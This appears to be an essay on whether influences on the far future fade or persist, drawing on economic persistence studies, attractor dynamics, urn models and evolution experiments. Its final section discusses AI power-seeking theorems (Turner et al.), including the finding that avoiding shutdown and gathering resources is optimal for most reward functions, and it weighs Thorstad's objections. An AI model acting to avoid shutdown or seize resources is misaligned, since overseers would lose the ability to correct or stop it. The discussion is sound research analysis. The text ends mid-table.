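Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control*, separate a system's state into a part that the planner's actions can affect and a part that they cannot. They show that a plan from a given start can have a steady turnpike only if the uncontrollable part dies away or settles at a constant value.

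In the reservoir example, suppose the ideal water level depends on the height of an old dam that the council cannot alter. Each possible height has its own turnpike, and the best plan approaches the one that fits the actual dam. The council can soon ignore the starting water level, but the height of the dam affects every later stage of its plan. If the ideal level instead rose by a centimetre every year for reasons outside the council's control, no steady level would be best, and the council would have to keep adjusting the water level to follow it.

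A constitution that nobody can amend would be like the dam. People with very different aims would all have to plan around it, and they would need to know what it required but not how its drafters agreed on it.

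## Whether large shocks in history left lasting effects

To test whether a shock had lasting effects, economists compare places it hit hard with similar places it mostly spared, and see whether the gap between them closes. Thorstad relies on such studies when he argues that few acts have large, lasting effects. Some of these studies find that even enormous damage faded within decades, while others find traces of events from several centuries ago.

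### Bombed cities and districts

In the Second World War, American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and killing about 300,000 people. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) followed 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965 to see whether the bombing changed their relative sizes. Some cities lost half their population as people died or fled, but about 80% of the sample was almost untouched.

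Davis and Weinstein's model resembles the quantity that keeps 90% of its deviation at each step. Each city has a normal share of the national population and keeps a fraction ρ of any deviation from one period to the next. A shock lasts forever if ρ is 1 and is gone by the next period if ρ is 0. A graph of cities' growth from 1947 to 1960 against their growth from 1940 to 1947 should then have a slope of ρ − 1. Cities also grew or shrank in wartime for reasons other than bombing, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of wartime growth that was predictable from deaths and destroyed buildings.

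The slope was −1.05, which puts ρ close to zero and means that the typical city had regained its former relative size by 1960. When Davis and Weinstein accounted for prewar growth, the slope was −0.76, so about 24% of the loss remained after 13 years. If the loss faded at a steady rate, its relaxation time was about nine years. By 1965 the slope was −1.03, which suggests that none of the loss remained, although the margin of error is wide enough that up to about 30% could have.

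Returning refugees may explain the recovery of most bombed cities, where far more people fled than died. But the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, and returning refugees could not replace the dead. Both cities still went back to their prewar growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly than most. Government spending on reconstruction explains little of the recovery. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it accounted for less than one percentage point of each city's growth, which ranged from 55% to 96%.

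Vietnam was much poorer than Japan and suffered heavier bombing. The United States dropped at least three times as many bombs, by weight, on Indochina as it had used in the Second World War. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 Vietnamese districts. The most heavily bombed tenth of these districts received about 70% of the bombs. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

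Commanders did not choose their targets at random, so bombed districts might already have been richer or poorer than others. To isolate the effect of bombing, Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South Vietnam. The heaviest bombing fell near that line, which American and Soviet negotiators had settled on in 1954 for reasons that had little to do with local economies.

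Miguel and Roland estimated that average bombing, compared with none, raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5, and the national poverty rate was 41%. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been slightly poorer in the early 1990s and then to have caught up. Average bombing was associated with about 10 percentage points more growth in consumption over the next decade. They also found no lasting harm to literacy, population density or access to electricity.

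The interval is narrow only for average bombing. For a district that received ten times the average, the same calculation gives an interval from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 35. Miguel and Roland also saw some signs that poverty stayed high in Quang Tri. The study is therefore much better evidence about the effects of typical bombing than about those of the heaviest bombing.

The government also helped the recovery. It had mobilised huge numbers of workers to rebuild, and heavily bombed provinces appear to have received more state investment per person in 1985. The damage may have faded because the state worked to reverse it, like the council that brings its reservoir back to the ideal level after a flood. Under a weaker government, the damage might have lasted.

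In neighbouring Laos, the damage may have lasted. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that the legacy of the war has held back the country's economic growth. Unexploded bombs may be part of the reason. Miguel and Roland note that they can spoil farmland and cost a great deal to remove. Bombs still in the ground also keep causing new harm, so the shock has not really ended.

### Shocks that seem to have lasted

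In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn (2008) estimated how many people slave traders took from each of 52 African countries between 1400 and 1900, and compared these numbers with income per person in 2000. These figures combine counts of people shipped from African ports with records of their ethnic identities (Nunn 2008, *Shackled to the Past*). The countries that lost the most people for their size are now the poorest. In most of his estimates, a country that lost ten times as many people per square kilometre had income per person roughly a fifth lower.

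Historians' accounts and early population figures suggest that the slave trade drew in the most developed parts of Africa. This is evidence against another explanation for the later poverty, that traders went to places that were already poor. Nunn also used the sailing distances from each country to the places that bought slaves, which affected how many people traders took. This method also suggested that the trade had reduced later incomes.

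In 2010 the economist Melissa Dell studied the mita, a system that forced Andean communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines from 1573 to 1812. Dell compared households on either side of the mita area's boundary. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, household consumption was about 25% lower inside the boundary, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common.

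In 2013, Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn studied an even older influence, the plough. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe, so it may have pushed women out of the fields. The researchers found that in societies whose ancestors used the plough, fewer women now have jobs and people hold less equal views about gender roles. Among immigrants' children who grew up in the same country, those with plough-using ancestors also tended to hold less equal views.

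### When neighbours resemble each other

Morgan Kelly argues in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many results of this kind could be accidents of geography. Kelly compares average incomes to heights on a map. Rich places tend to border other rich places, so the map shows a few broad hills and valleys. A map of some unrelated fact about the past, such as the number of medieval heresy trials, would show a similar pattern. With so few hills on each, the hills on the two maps will often line up by luck. A test that treats every town as separate evidence will then count one or two coincidences as hundreds.

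Economists usually judge such results by the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If the observations are independent and there is no real effect, the t-statistic is beyond 2 in either direction only about 5% of the time. Kelly simulated 200 towns scattered across a square and gave each town two unrelated random values, both similar to those of its neighbours. When this similarity mostly disappeared over 0.3 of the square's width (about 180 kilometres on a map of Germany), nearly half of the tests gave a t-statistic above 2 and a quarter gave one above 3. Keeping false positives to the usual 5% would have required a cutoff of 5.5.

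The problem is worse in studies that compare places on either side of a border. Kelly placed random patterns with the same relative range over the Peruvian towns in Dell's study. Half of the patterns produced a difference across the old mita boundary with a t-statistic above 7.5.

Kelly then examined 27 published studies, replacing their historical variables with random maps to see how often the random maps explained modern outcomes better. Only about a quarter of the results held up. The slave-trade result was one of the stronger ones, with random maps explaining outcomes better in only about 1% of simulations, compared with about 10% for the plough result. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied simple checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

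Conley and Kelly (2024) went further in a later paper, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, which retested one leading result from each of 30 studies. They first added simple trends, such as world region or position on the map. Their full procedure instead fits a flexible surface to the map and, where necessary, uses standard errors that allow for similarity across very large areas. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level under the strictest version. The table gives p-values for three of the studies. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

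| Study | Observations | Original p-value | With simple trends | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trades and income | 52 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Plough and women's roles | 139 | under 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.28 |
| Mita and consumption | 1,477 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Conley and Kelly judged ordinary standard errors adequate for the slave trades and the plough once they had fitted the surface. With the stricter standard errors, the p-value for the slave trades rises to 0.24.

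None of this shows that the effects are absent. Conley and Kelly say that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that we cannot tell which from the available data. Their strictest method usually divides the map into only four large areas, so a result needs a t-statistic of about 3.2 to count as significant. A real effect of moderate size could easily fail that test. They also warn that a weak result in one regression does not discredit the rest of the paper.

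Defenders of the original studies can reply that the slave trades hit some broad stretches of Africa much harder than others, so part of the regional pattern in incomes may be a legacy of the trade. Removing that pattern would then remove some of the real effect. They can also point out that the plough study compared not only countries but also children of immigrants who grew up in the same place. That comparison helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, since neighbouring countries of origin share much more than a history of ploughing.

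Recent work on methods addresses the problem. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, showed that strong similarity between neighbouring places can produce false positives even after the standard corrections, and developed tests to detect such similarity. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, turned Müller and Watson's methods into software for other researchers. Voth also co-wrote a study linking medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis, one of the 30 studies that Conley and Kelly retested. According to *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026), researchers now usually correct their standard errors for correlation between places.

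The same criticism affects studies that find no lasting effect. Miguel and Roland tried an older correction for similarity between neighbours and found that it changed little, but Kelly's simulations suggest that this correction is often too small. A larger correction would widen their interval, so the bombing could have had a bigger lasting effect than they thought. The Japanese result is less sensitive to this problem, because even if its standard error were three times as large, the main estimate would still be more than three standard errors away from no recovery at all.

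### What comparisons between places miss

Suppose a war lowers incomes by 30% across a country and by a further 10% in bombed districts. If the extra loss disappears, bombed and unbombed districts will have the same income, and a comparison between them will show no lasting effect. Yet the whole country may still be 30% poorer than it would have been without the war.

Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the national population, which would stay the same if every city shrank by half, so their results show nothing about what the war did to Japan as a whole. As Thorstad acknowledges, the atomic bombing ended a major war, which affected every Japanese city, bombed or not. Miguel and Roland acknowledge the same limit. They note that income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. They treat the gap only as a hint of what the war may have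 cost Vietnam, because these countries also differ in many other ways.

Migration and investment can also spread a local loss over a wider area. If workers leave a ruined district and investors move in to rebuild it, its income may soon match that of its neighbours, partly because the neighbours now have less. The gap between them then closes before the region as a whole has recovered.

The events that Greaves and MacAskill think could have lasting effects, such as a change in who governs the world, would affect almost everyone, so comparing districts would not reveal those effects even if they never faded.

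Counting published studies also can't show how often effects last, because researchers choose which shocks to study and journals choose which results to print. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 historical shocks had lasting effects. If economists published papers on 15 of those and on 15 of the other 980, half of the papers would report persistence, although only 2% of the shocks had lasting effects. The bias could also run the other way, since a city's recovery from an atomic bomb makes a striking paper too. Communities that a shock wiped out may also be missing from modern data. Thorstad's observation that findings of persistence are rare therefore doesn't establish what share of all shocks had lasting effects.

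The record is also short. The bombing studies cover about two or three decades after the bombs fell, and the mita ended little more than two centuries ago. An effect that halves every 200 years would look very persistent in such a study, but only 0.1% would remain after 2,000 years.

A short record can also hide permanent effects. If 95% of the damage to a Japanese city faded with a relaxation time of nine years and the other 5% never faded, about 18% of the damage would have remained in 1965, well within Davis and Weinstein's margin of error. A thousand years later, only the permanent part would be left. Davis and Weinstein admit that they can't rule out a small permanent component, and that one might take thousands of years to shape the pattern of city sizes.

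### One attractor or several

A city that returns to its old size after a shock may have only one attractor, or it may have several and the shock was too weak to move it from one to another. If Japan's cities had more than one, their recovery shows that even the bombing was too weak to move them.

Davis and Weinstein favour a single attractor that depends mainly on geography, citing population records and archaeological finds from 39 Japanese regions. The correlation between regions' population densities in 725 and in 1998 is 0.60, even though Japan's total population grew more than 26-fold over that period. The density of archaeological sites from about 300 BC to AD 300 correlates at 0.67 with population density in 1998. Coasts, rivers and plains attracted people throughout, whatever the economy was like. Davis and Weinstein wonder whether Japan is a special case, because its mountains leave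 few good places to settle. An early lead that kept attracting newcomers could also produce these correlations.

In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2004) looked directly for evidence of several attractors in eight manufacturing industries across 114 Japanese cities and found none. Cities typically recovered their populations, their shares of national manufacturing, and even the particular industries they had before.

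Evidence from inside Hiroshima is harder to fit with a single attractor. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that the destroyed city centre became the main hub of economic activity again within five years. Measured natural advantages do not explain why. Perhaps people rebuilt there because they expected everyone else to. If that is right, another district could have served just as well, and people chose the old centre because they remembered where it had been.

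The evidence from Germany is mixed. Miguel and Roland cite one study that found German cities recovered from wartime bombing much as Japanese cities did, and later work that found some evidence that a city can have more than one stable size.

The clearest case for several attractors comes from a different kind of test, in which researchers see whether an effect remains after its original cause disappears. In 2012 the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied American rivers at the points where rapids forced boats to stop. Traders had to carry goods overland there, a practice called portage, and towns grew up to serve them. Richmond, Virginia, is at one such site. Canals and railways made portage unnecessary long ago, but population is still concentrated at these sites, if anything more than before. Unless the sites have some other lasting advantage, their towns probably persist because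 existing towns attract people and businesses. Many other stretches of river might have supported equally stable towns if traders had once needed to stop there.

Even if the effects of the slave trades, the mita and the plough are real, the evidence does not show whether they are slowly fading or reflect a second attractor. Finding out would require measuring the gap at several dates, as Bleakley and Lin did. If one country is 20% poorer than another today because of the slave trades, that could be the remains of a 40% gap that is still closing, or a stable difference that will be just as large in 2100.

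## What decides which lasting state is reached

If a society has several attractors, something must have determined which one it reached, and the widening argument can apply again here. In the two-valley system, moving a ball near the ridge by 0.02 could decide which valley it stayed in permanently. If the world is ever that close to a ridge, a goal a thousand years ahead could depend on many small events that happen while the world is there.

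A ball near the ridge also moves slowly. Under the same equation, a ball that starts at 0.01 takes about 4 units of time to get halfway to the valley bottom, and one that starts at 0.000001 takes about 13. During that time, further nudges can send it back over the ridge. Small events can therefore influence a system for longer the closer it comes to an edge.

### How near an edge has to be

Mathematicians call the edge between two basins a basin boundary. The ridge is a simple boundary, a single point on a line. Suppose an observer knows only that the ball starts somewhere between −2 and 2, and measures its position to within 0.01. The forecast is in doubt only if the ball is within 0.01 of the ridge, which happens in 0.5% of cases. An instrument ten times as precise cuts this to 0.05%.

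Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that systems with several attractors commonly need far more accurate measurements than this. Let f(ε) be the share of starting states whose final attractor remains uncertain when the observer measures them to within ε. For small ε,

f(ε) is proportional to ε^α,

where α is the "uncertainty exponent". It equals 1 if the boundary is smooth. It is smaller if the boundary is fractal, meaning that it shows new detail however closely anyone looks.

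*Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019) gives the exponent α for a textbook fractal, the Cantor set. In this example, the middle third of a line of length 1 is assigned to attractor A. The middle thirds of the two remaining pieces go to attractor B, the middle thirds of what then remains go to A, and so on. After k rounds, the undecided pieces are each 3⁻ᵏ long and together make up (2/3)ᵏ of the line. Measuring three times as precisely therefore removes only a third of the uncertainty, so α is about 0.37.

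Smaller exponents make forecasting much harder. If α is 0.1, measuring ten times as precisely reduces the uncertain share by only 21%. Reducing it tenfold would require measurements 10 billion times as precise, according to *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024).

Lamb and Le (2025), in *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, found an exponent of 0.182 in a simple model of two linked nerve cells. Each cell fires regularly on its own, but the pair can settle into either regular or chaotic firing, depending on its starting state. Lamb and Le nudged many starting states to see whether the outcome changed. When they made the nudges 256 times smaller, the share of states they counted as uncertain fell only from 84% to 37%. *Riddled Basins of Attraction in Systems Exhibiting Extreme Events* (2017) reports a far lower exponent, 0.00000075,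 so no realistic gain in precision would help predict the outcome.

A small disturbance can push a system out of even a large basin if the system is near the boundary. *Basin entropy* (2016) notes that two systems can have basins of the same size, one with a smooth boundary and the other with a fractal one. In Lamb and Le's model, the chaotic basin fills about 82% of the region they examined, but its boundary is so convoluted that much of the basin lies close to it.

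The exponent also gives a very rough idea of how often a small event changes the final state. A nudge one millionth the size of the whole range would change it in about one case in a million if α were 1, but in about one case in four if α were 0.1. If the boundaries between possible long-run futures were fractal, a great many trivial events could affect which future is reached.

But that would mostly be causal dependence, like the lottery's dependence on a nudge to the drum, because nobody could tell which way a given event would push. Fewer events matter near a smooth boundary, but someone who knows where the boundary is also knows which direction to push. A nearby smooth boundary therefore gives an agent more reason to act than a fractal one. All the exponents above come from equations, and nobody has measured one for a society.

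### Accidents that come early

Some systems have no fixed boundary between lasting states, and early events matter more than later ones only because less has happened before them. The standard example is an urn that George Pólya studied. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles near a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

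On average, the first n draws settle

n / (n + 2)

of the variance in that final share. The first draw settles a third of it, 18 draws settle 90%, and 198 draws settle 99%, however long the run.

If the first ball drawn is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected share of red is 2/3 at every later date. If the first ball is blue, the expected share is 1/3. Draw 101 also has a permanent effect, but it changes the expected share by only 1/103, because the urn already holds 102 balls.

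The first few draws from the urn account for nearly all the variance in the final share, whereas for the quantity that keeps 90% of its deviation at each step, the last 20 steps before the target date did. The widening argument doesn't hold for long in either system. In the urn, extending the horizon from a thousand draws to a million adds almost nothing to what the final share depends on.

A draw matters less the more balls the urn already holds. If the urn starts with m balls, the first n draws settle n/(n + m) of the variance. With 100 balls, the first 18 draws settle only 15%, and it takes 900 to settle 90%. MacAskill estimates that this century will settle about a third of the variance in the future's value, the same share as the first draw from an urn of two balls or the first 50 draws from an urn of 100.

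In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model in which early accidents can lead one technology to take over the whole market. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. While the two are close, customers follow their own tastes, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random. Once A is far enough ahead, even customers who naturally prefer B choose A, so B never gains another customer.

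Suppose this happens when either technology leads by ten. The contest then lasts 100 customers on average. Until it ends, each customer raises or lowers A's chance of winning by five percentage points. After that, customers' tastes no longer affect the outcome. The influence of new arrivals declines gradually in the urn, but in Arthur's model it stops abruptly, at a moment nobody can predict from the start.

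Arthur also showed that the worse technology can win, for example if the better one improves slowly at first. The best-known supposed case is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy tests in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining typists on it within days. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the Navy tests were unreliable and that Dvorak may have been involved in them. They also cited a 1956 government study that found no benefit from retraining.

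Their reply weakens the claim that the market got stuck with a bad keyboard, but it doesn't show that QWERTY was bound to win. If several layouts are about equally good, a goal that people type quickly in 2126 hardly depends on what typewriter makers did in the 1870s, but a goal that they use one particular layout depends on it heavily.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun the 1870s to see how often QWERTY would have won. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same small market many times. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them from a site popular with teenagers and young adults. Visitors could listen to, rate and download the songs.

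A fifth of the visitors saw nothing about other people's choices, and the team used these visitors' downloads to measure each song's quality. The team randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The team ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. The first version showed the songs in random order, and the second listed the most downloaded songs first.

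In every world, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose independently. A song's success also varied more from one world to another than it did between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The experiment shows that social influence makes success harder to predict, but it doesn't show that the differences between worlds would have lasted. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. Popularity matched quality more closely in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first version of the experiment, the average rank correlation between the two rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 or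 so expected if people had chosen on quality alone. In the one exception, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won in all seven other worlds of the same version.

Van de Rijt argues that a worse option can keep its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. In Pólya's urn the two are equal, so an early lead neither grows nor shrinks on average. When people give some weight to their own judgement, their chance of choosing the worse option is lower than its share. In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first choosers pick it. If the next people give equal weight to their own preferences and the earlier choices, 55% of them choose A, and the lead starts to shrink.

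A's lead may shrink slowly. If everyone keeps going halfway, the excess in A's share falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of choices so far. Cutting the excess to a tenth takes a hundred times as many choices, so a fading lead could easily look permanent in a short experiment.

Van de Rijt therefore ran a longer experiment in which 5,068 people made seven choices between pairs of options, such as two wallpapers or two imaginary election candidates. The less preferred option began with a fake share of about 93% but lost its majority in all seven cases. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an earlier study with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts had inverted the true popularity of songs. The false popularity became real for most songs, although the very best ones recovered. Van de Rijt's analysis of the same data suggests that the false leads were still shrinking when the study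 ended.

The result changed in another version, where van de Rijt let participants choose only from the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the program recorded that choice automatically. The worse option won permanently in two of the seven cases. Keyboards and technical standards may be more like this version, because someone who picks an unpopular one loses the benefit of sharing it with other people. As van de Rijt acknowledges, the finding that early leads fade does not apply to such cases. Imitation alone seems too weak to create lasting states if latecomers can easily try the alternatives.

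### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists can rerun history more literally, because bacteria survive freezing. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh glucose solution, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample. The experiment is still running, and has moved back to Michigan State University after 7,000 generations in Texas (Barrick 2025, *Return of the coli*).

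All 12 populations came to grow faster than their ancestor. The solution also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 15 years and 31,500 generations, one population began to eat it, and the citrate eaters soon dominated that flask. None of the other 11 populations had done so after 30 years, as Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*.

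In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether one very rare mutation was enough to explain this. They thawed bacteria from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again. If it had been enough, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate eaters. But none appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. Blount, Borland and Lenski concluded that by about generation 20,000 the population had acquired a mutation that made the later change more likely.

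The Scientist's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* explains that such "potentiating mutations" bring no visible advantage when they occur. Someone watching the flask at generation 20,000 could not have known that the population had moved closer to a different lasting state.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute how much we can learn from the episode about chance in evolution. In 2016, they and a colleague selected directly for bacteria that could eat citrate and obtained them in as few as 12 generations. The long delay may therefore be due more to the conditions in Lenski's flasks, where the bacteria received fresh glucose every day, than to any difficulty in evolving the ability. That would not explain why samples from different dates behaved differently under the same conditions, but it suggests that changing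 the environment can make a rare outcome common.

The new arrangement wasn't permanent either. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* that citrate eaters and non-eaters lived side by side for more than 10,000 generations before the non-eaters died out.

All 12 populations of bacteria came to grow faster, so someone who wanted that outcome in 1988 could have ignored nearly every individual mutation. But getting citrate eaters in one particular flask would have depended on at least one mutation that nobody could have recognised as important.

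### When cities have more than one possible future

The histories of songs and bacteria don't show whether a whole economy has several attractors. Allen and Donaldson (2020), in *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, worked out when an economy can have several, using a model where people choose where to live. A place's productivity and appeal depend on how many people live there now and how many lived there one period earlier. Past residents matter because they leave behind houses, sewers and useful knowledge.

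In the model, each starting point leads to only one future if the pull of the current population is weak enough. There can be several steady states if the combined pull of the current and past populations is strong enough. When both conditions hold, the starting point determines the economy's path, and different starting points can lead to permanently different distributions of population.

Allen and Donaldson illustrate this with three identical towns whose productivity is proportional to

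L(t)^a × L(t−1)^b,

where L(t) is the current population and L(t−1) is the previous one. If a is −0.2 and b is 0, crowding makes a town less productive and the three populations quickly even out. If a and b are both 0, they even out more slowly. If a is 0 and b is 0.2, there are three stable outcomes, each with people concentrated in a different town. An arbitrarily small early lead then decides which town becomes the big one. This is one way that portage towns could have outlived the need for portage.

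For the United States, they fitted the model to data on 4,975 places from 1800 to 2000. They then paired places with similar populations in 1900, such as Buffalo and Cincinnati, and ran 100 simulations. In each one, a place was randomly given either its own 1900 productivity or its partner's. For the typical place, a 10% loss of population in 1900 left it about 4% smaller in 2000. If such a loss faded at a steady rate, its relaxation time would be about a century, compared with about nine years for Japan's bombed cities.

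Whether the loss ever disappears depends on how strongly past population attracts people, which can be estimated only roughly from the data. The swaps had permanent effects across much of the plausible range, but not all of it. In many of the simulations with permanent effects, long-run national welfare differed by a factor of almost two. Allen and Donaldson call running the model so far into the future a heroic exercise, so these figures are better evidence that lasting effects are possible than that they will occur.

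On these estimates, the American economy is close to the line between having one attractor and having several. Crossing that line creates or removes attractors, whereas crossing the ridge between two valleys changes which attractor the system approaches. For example, if cheap remote work greatly weakened the pull of existing cities, an old accident that had fixed their sizes could stop mattering.

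### Near an edge or far from one

If basins are wide and the present is far from any edge, most influences are more likely to wash out. The signs of this would be quick recovery from large shocks, and separate histories that end in the same place despite different accidents. Japan's bombed cities, van de Rijt's seven choices and the faster growth of all 12 bacterial populations fit this description. But quick recovery is weaker evidence if the boundary might be fractal, because a slightly larger or smaller shock could then have had a different result.

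The widening argument would be stronger if basins were narrow and the present were near an edge. If a line is divided into basins of equal width, and the system is equally likely to be anywhere on it, the chance that a small push in a given direction changes the final state is the size of the push divided by the width of a basin, so narrower basins make a change more likely. Closely matched rivals would suggest that the present is near an edge, especially if each gains from being ahead, as in Arthur's model. Very slow recovery from shocks would also suggest this, although a system with only one attractor can recover slowly too.

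Even near an edge, the extra dependence comes mostly around the time of the crossing. If the world crosses an important edge at random, once every thousand years on average, the chance of a crossing is 1% within ten years and about 10% within a century. Over these horizons, a more distant goal is more likely to depend on the many small events that decide a crossing. That likelihood stops growing once the world enters a state it never leaves.

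## What an agent with a distant goal must track and control

If the distant future depends on only a few variables, an agent with a distant goal has less to watch than the widening argument implies. But it may face more competition, because those variables may also matter to everyone else's goals.

John Wentworth, who proposed the Telephone Theorem, argues that anything far from an object responds only to a summary of it, because the object's influence passes through many unobserved intermediate things that add noise. The rest of a computer responds to whether a transistor is on or off, but not to its exact voltage. The pull of one star on another depends on its mass and position, but not on the plasma churning inside it. An agent whose goals don't concern voltages or plasma therefore has reason to control only the summary.

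Wentworth applies the same reasoning to time. What an agent can do in the far future depends mainly on the resources it acquires, and very little on its other choices today. Wentworth's example is the strategy game StarCraft. An army's exact position now hardly affects where it can be much later, because the map is finite and the army can go anywhere on it. A player who puts a building in the wrong place can tear it down and build another. The lasting effect of such mistakes is that the player has fewer resources. Agents with very different goals therefore compete for the same resources.

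Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, largely agreed but pointed out that some agents would not care even about the summary. An agent that values every outcome equally has no use for resources.

The argument is most convincing where agents can undo their mistakes by spending resources, as in StarCraft. No amount of money will bring back an extinct species or a burnt manuscript that had no copies, so an agent whose goal concerns a particular species or manuscript has to protect it directly. "Resources" is also a broad term. If it covers money, energy, land, allies and a good reputation, an agent may still have to keep track of a great deal.

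### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result about Markov decision processes. These are Markov chains in which the action an agent chooses at each step affects the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent wants as much reward as possible over time. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the agent's horizon.

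Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, V(s) is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts there, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for ever or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers.

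For example, a traveller at a junction can turn left to a village and settle there, or turn right to a depot with tracks to three other villages. If the discount factor γ is close to 0, only the next stop counts, so left and right are equally likely to be the better choice. If γ is 0.99, the stop at the depot accounts for only 1% of the weight, and the rest depends on where the traveller settles. As γ approaches 1, turning right is better whenever the best of the four villages is on the right, which is true for three quarters of the ways of assigning four different rewards to the villages.

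Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the best policies ignore temporary rewards. For most reward functions, these policies end up in the part of the environment with more lasting states, provided that it contains a copy of everything the smaller part offers. Being shut down is a single lasting state, so avoiding it is best for most reward functions if the agent can reach several others. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is best for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

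A longer horizon therefore gives the agent less reason to care about temporary details and more reason to care about access to lasting states. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents around them, but the theorem does not show this.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it follows the best possible policy. It also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, although designers choose reward functions for a purpose. The proof covers where the agent ends up but not how it gets there. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

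Trained AI systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the result to many non-optimal agents, including some that choose partly at random. The agent only has to be "retargetable", meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward it learns from, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If more outcomes require staying on than shutting down, most settings will lead the agent to stay on. Turner has since called the earlier focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment.

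Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection. Even if power would help with many goals, it does not follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many goals, he notes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the theorems do not establish that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Defining power as the ability to achieve goals makes it easier to prove that agents will seek it, but leaves open whether seeking it would harm anyone.

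Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and its answer was no, on moral grounds. But a model's answers in a chat are weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

The traveller's choice supports the point about degree. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of 10 villages is worth 0.91 on average and the best of 100 is worth 0.99. The traveller has a reason to want access to the other 90 villages, but not if getting it means giving up more than 0.08 of reward. An agent whose possible rewards had no upper limit could gain much more from extra options.

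### Four distant goals

The table applies these ideas to four goals with very different horizons.

| Goal | What fades | What needs constant correction | What the agent must control |
|---|---|---|---|
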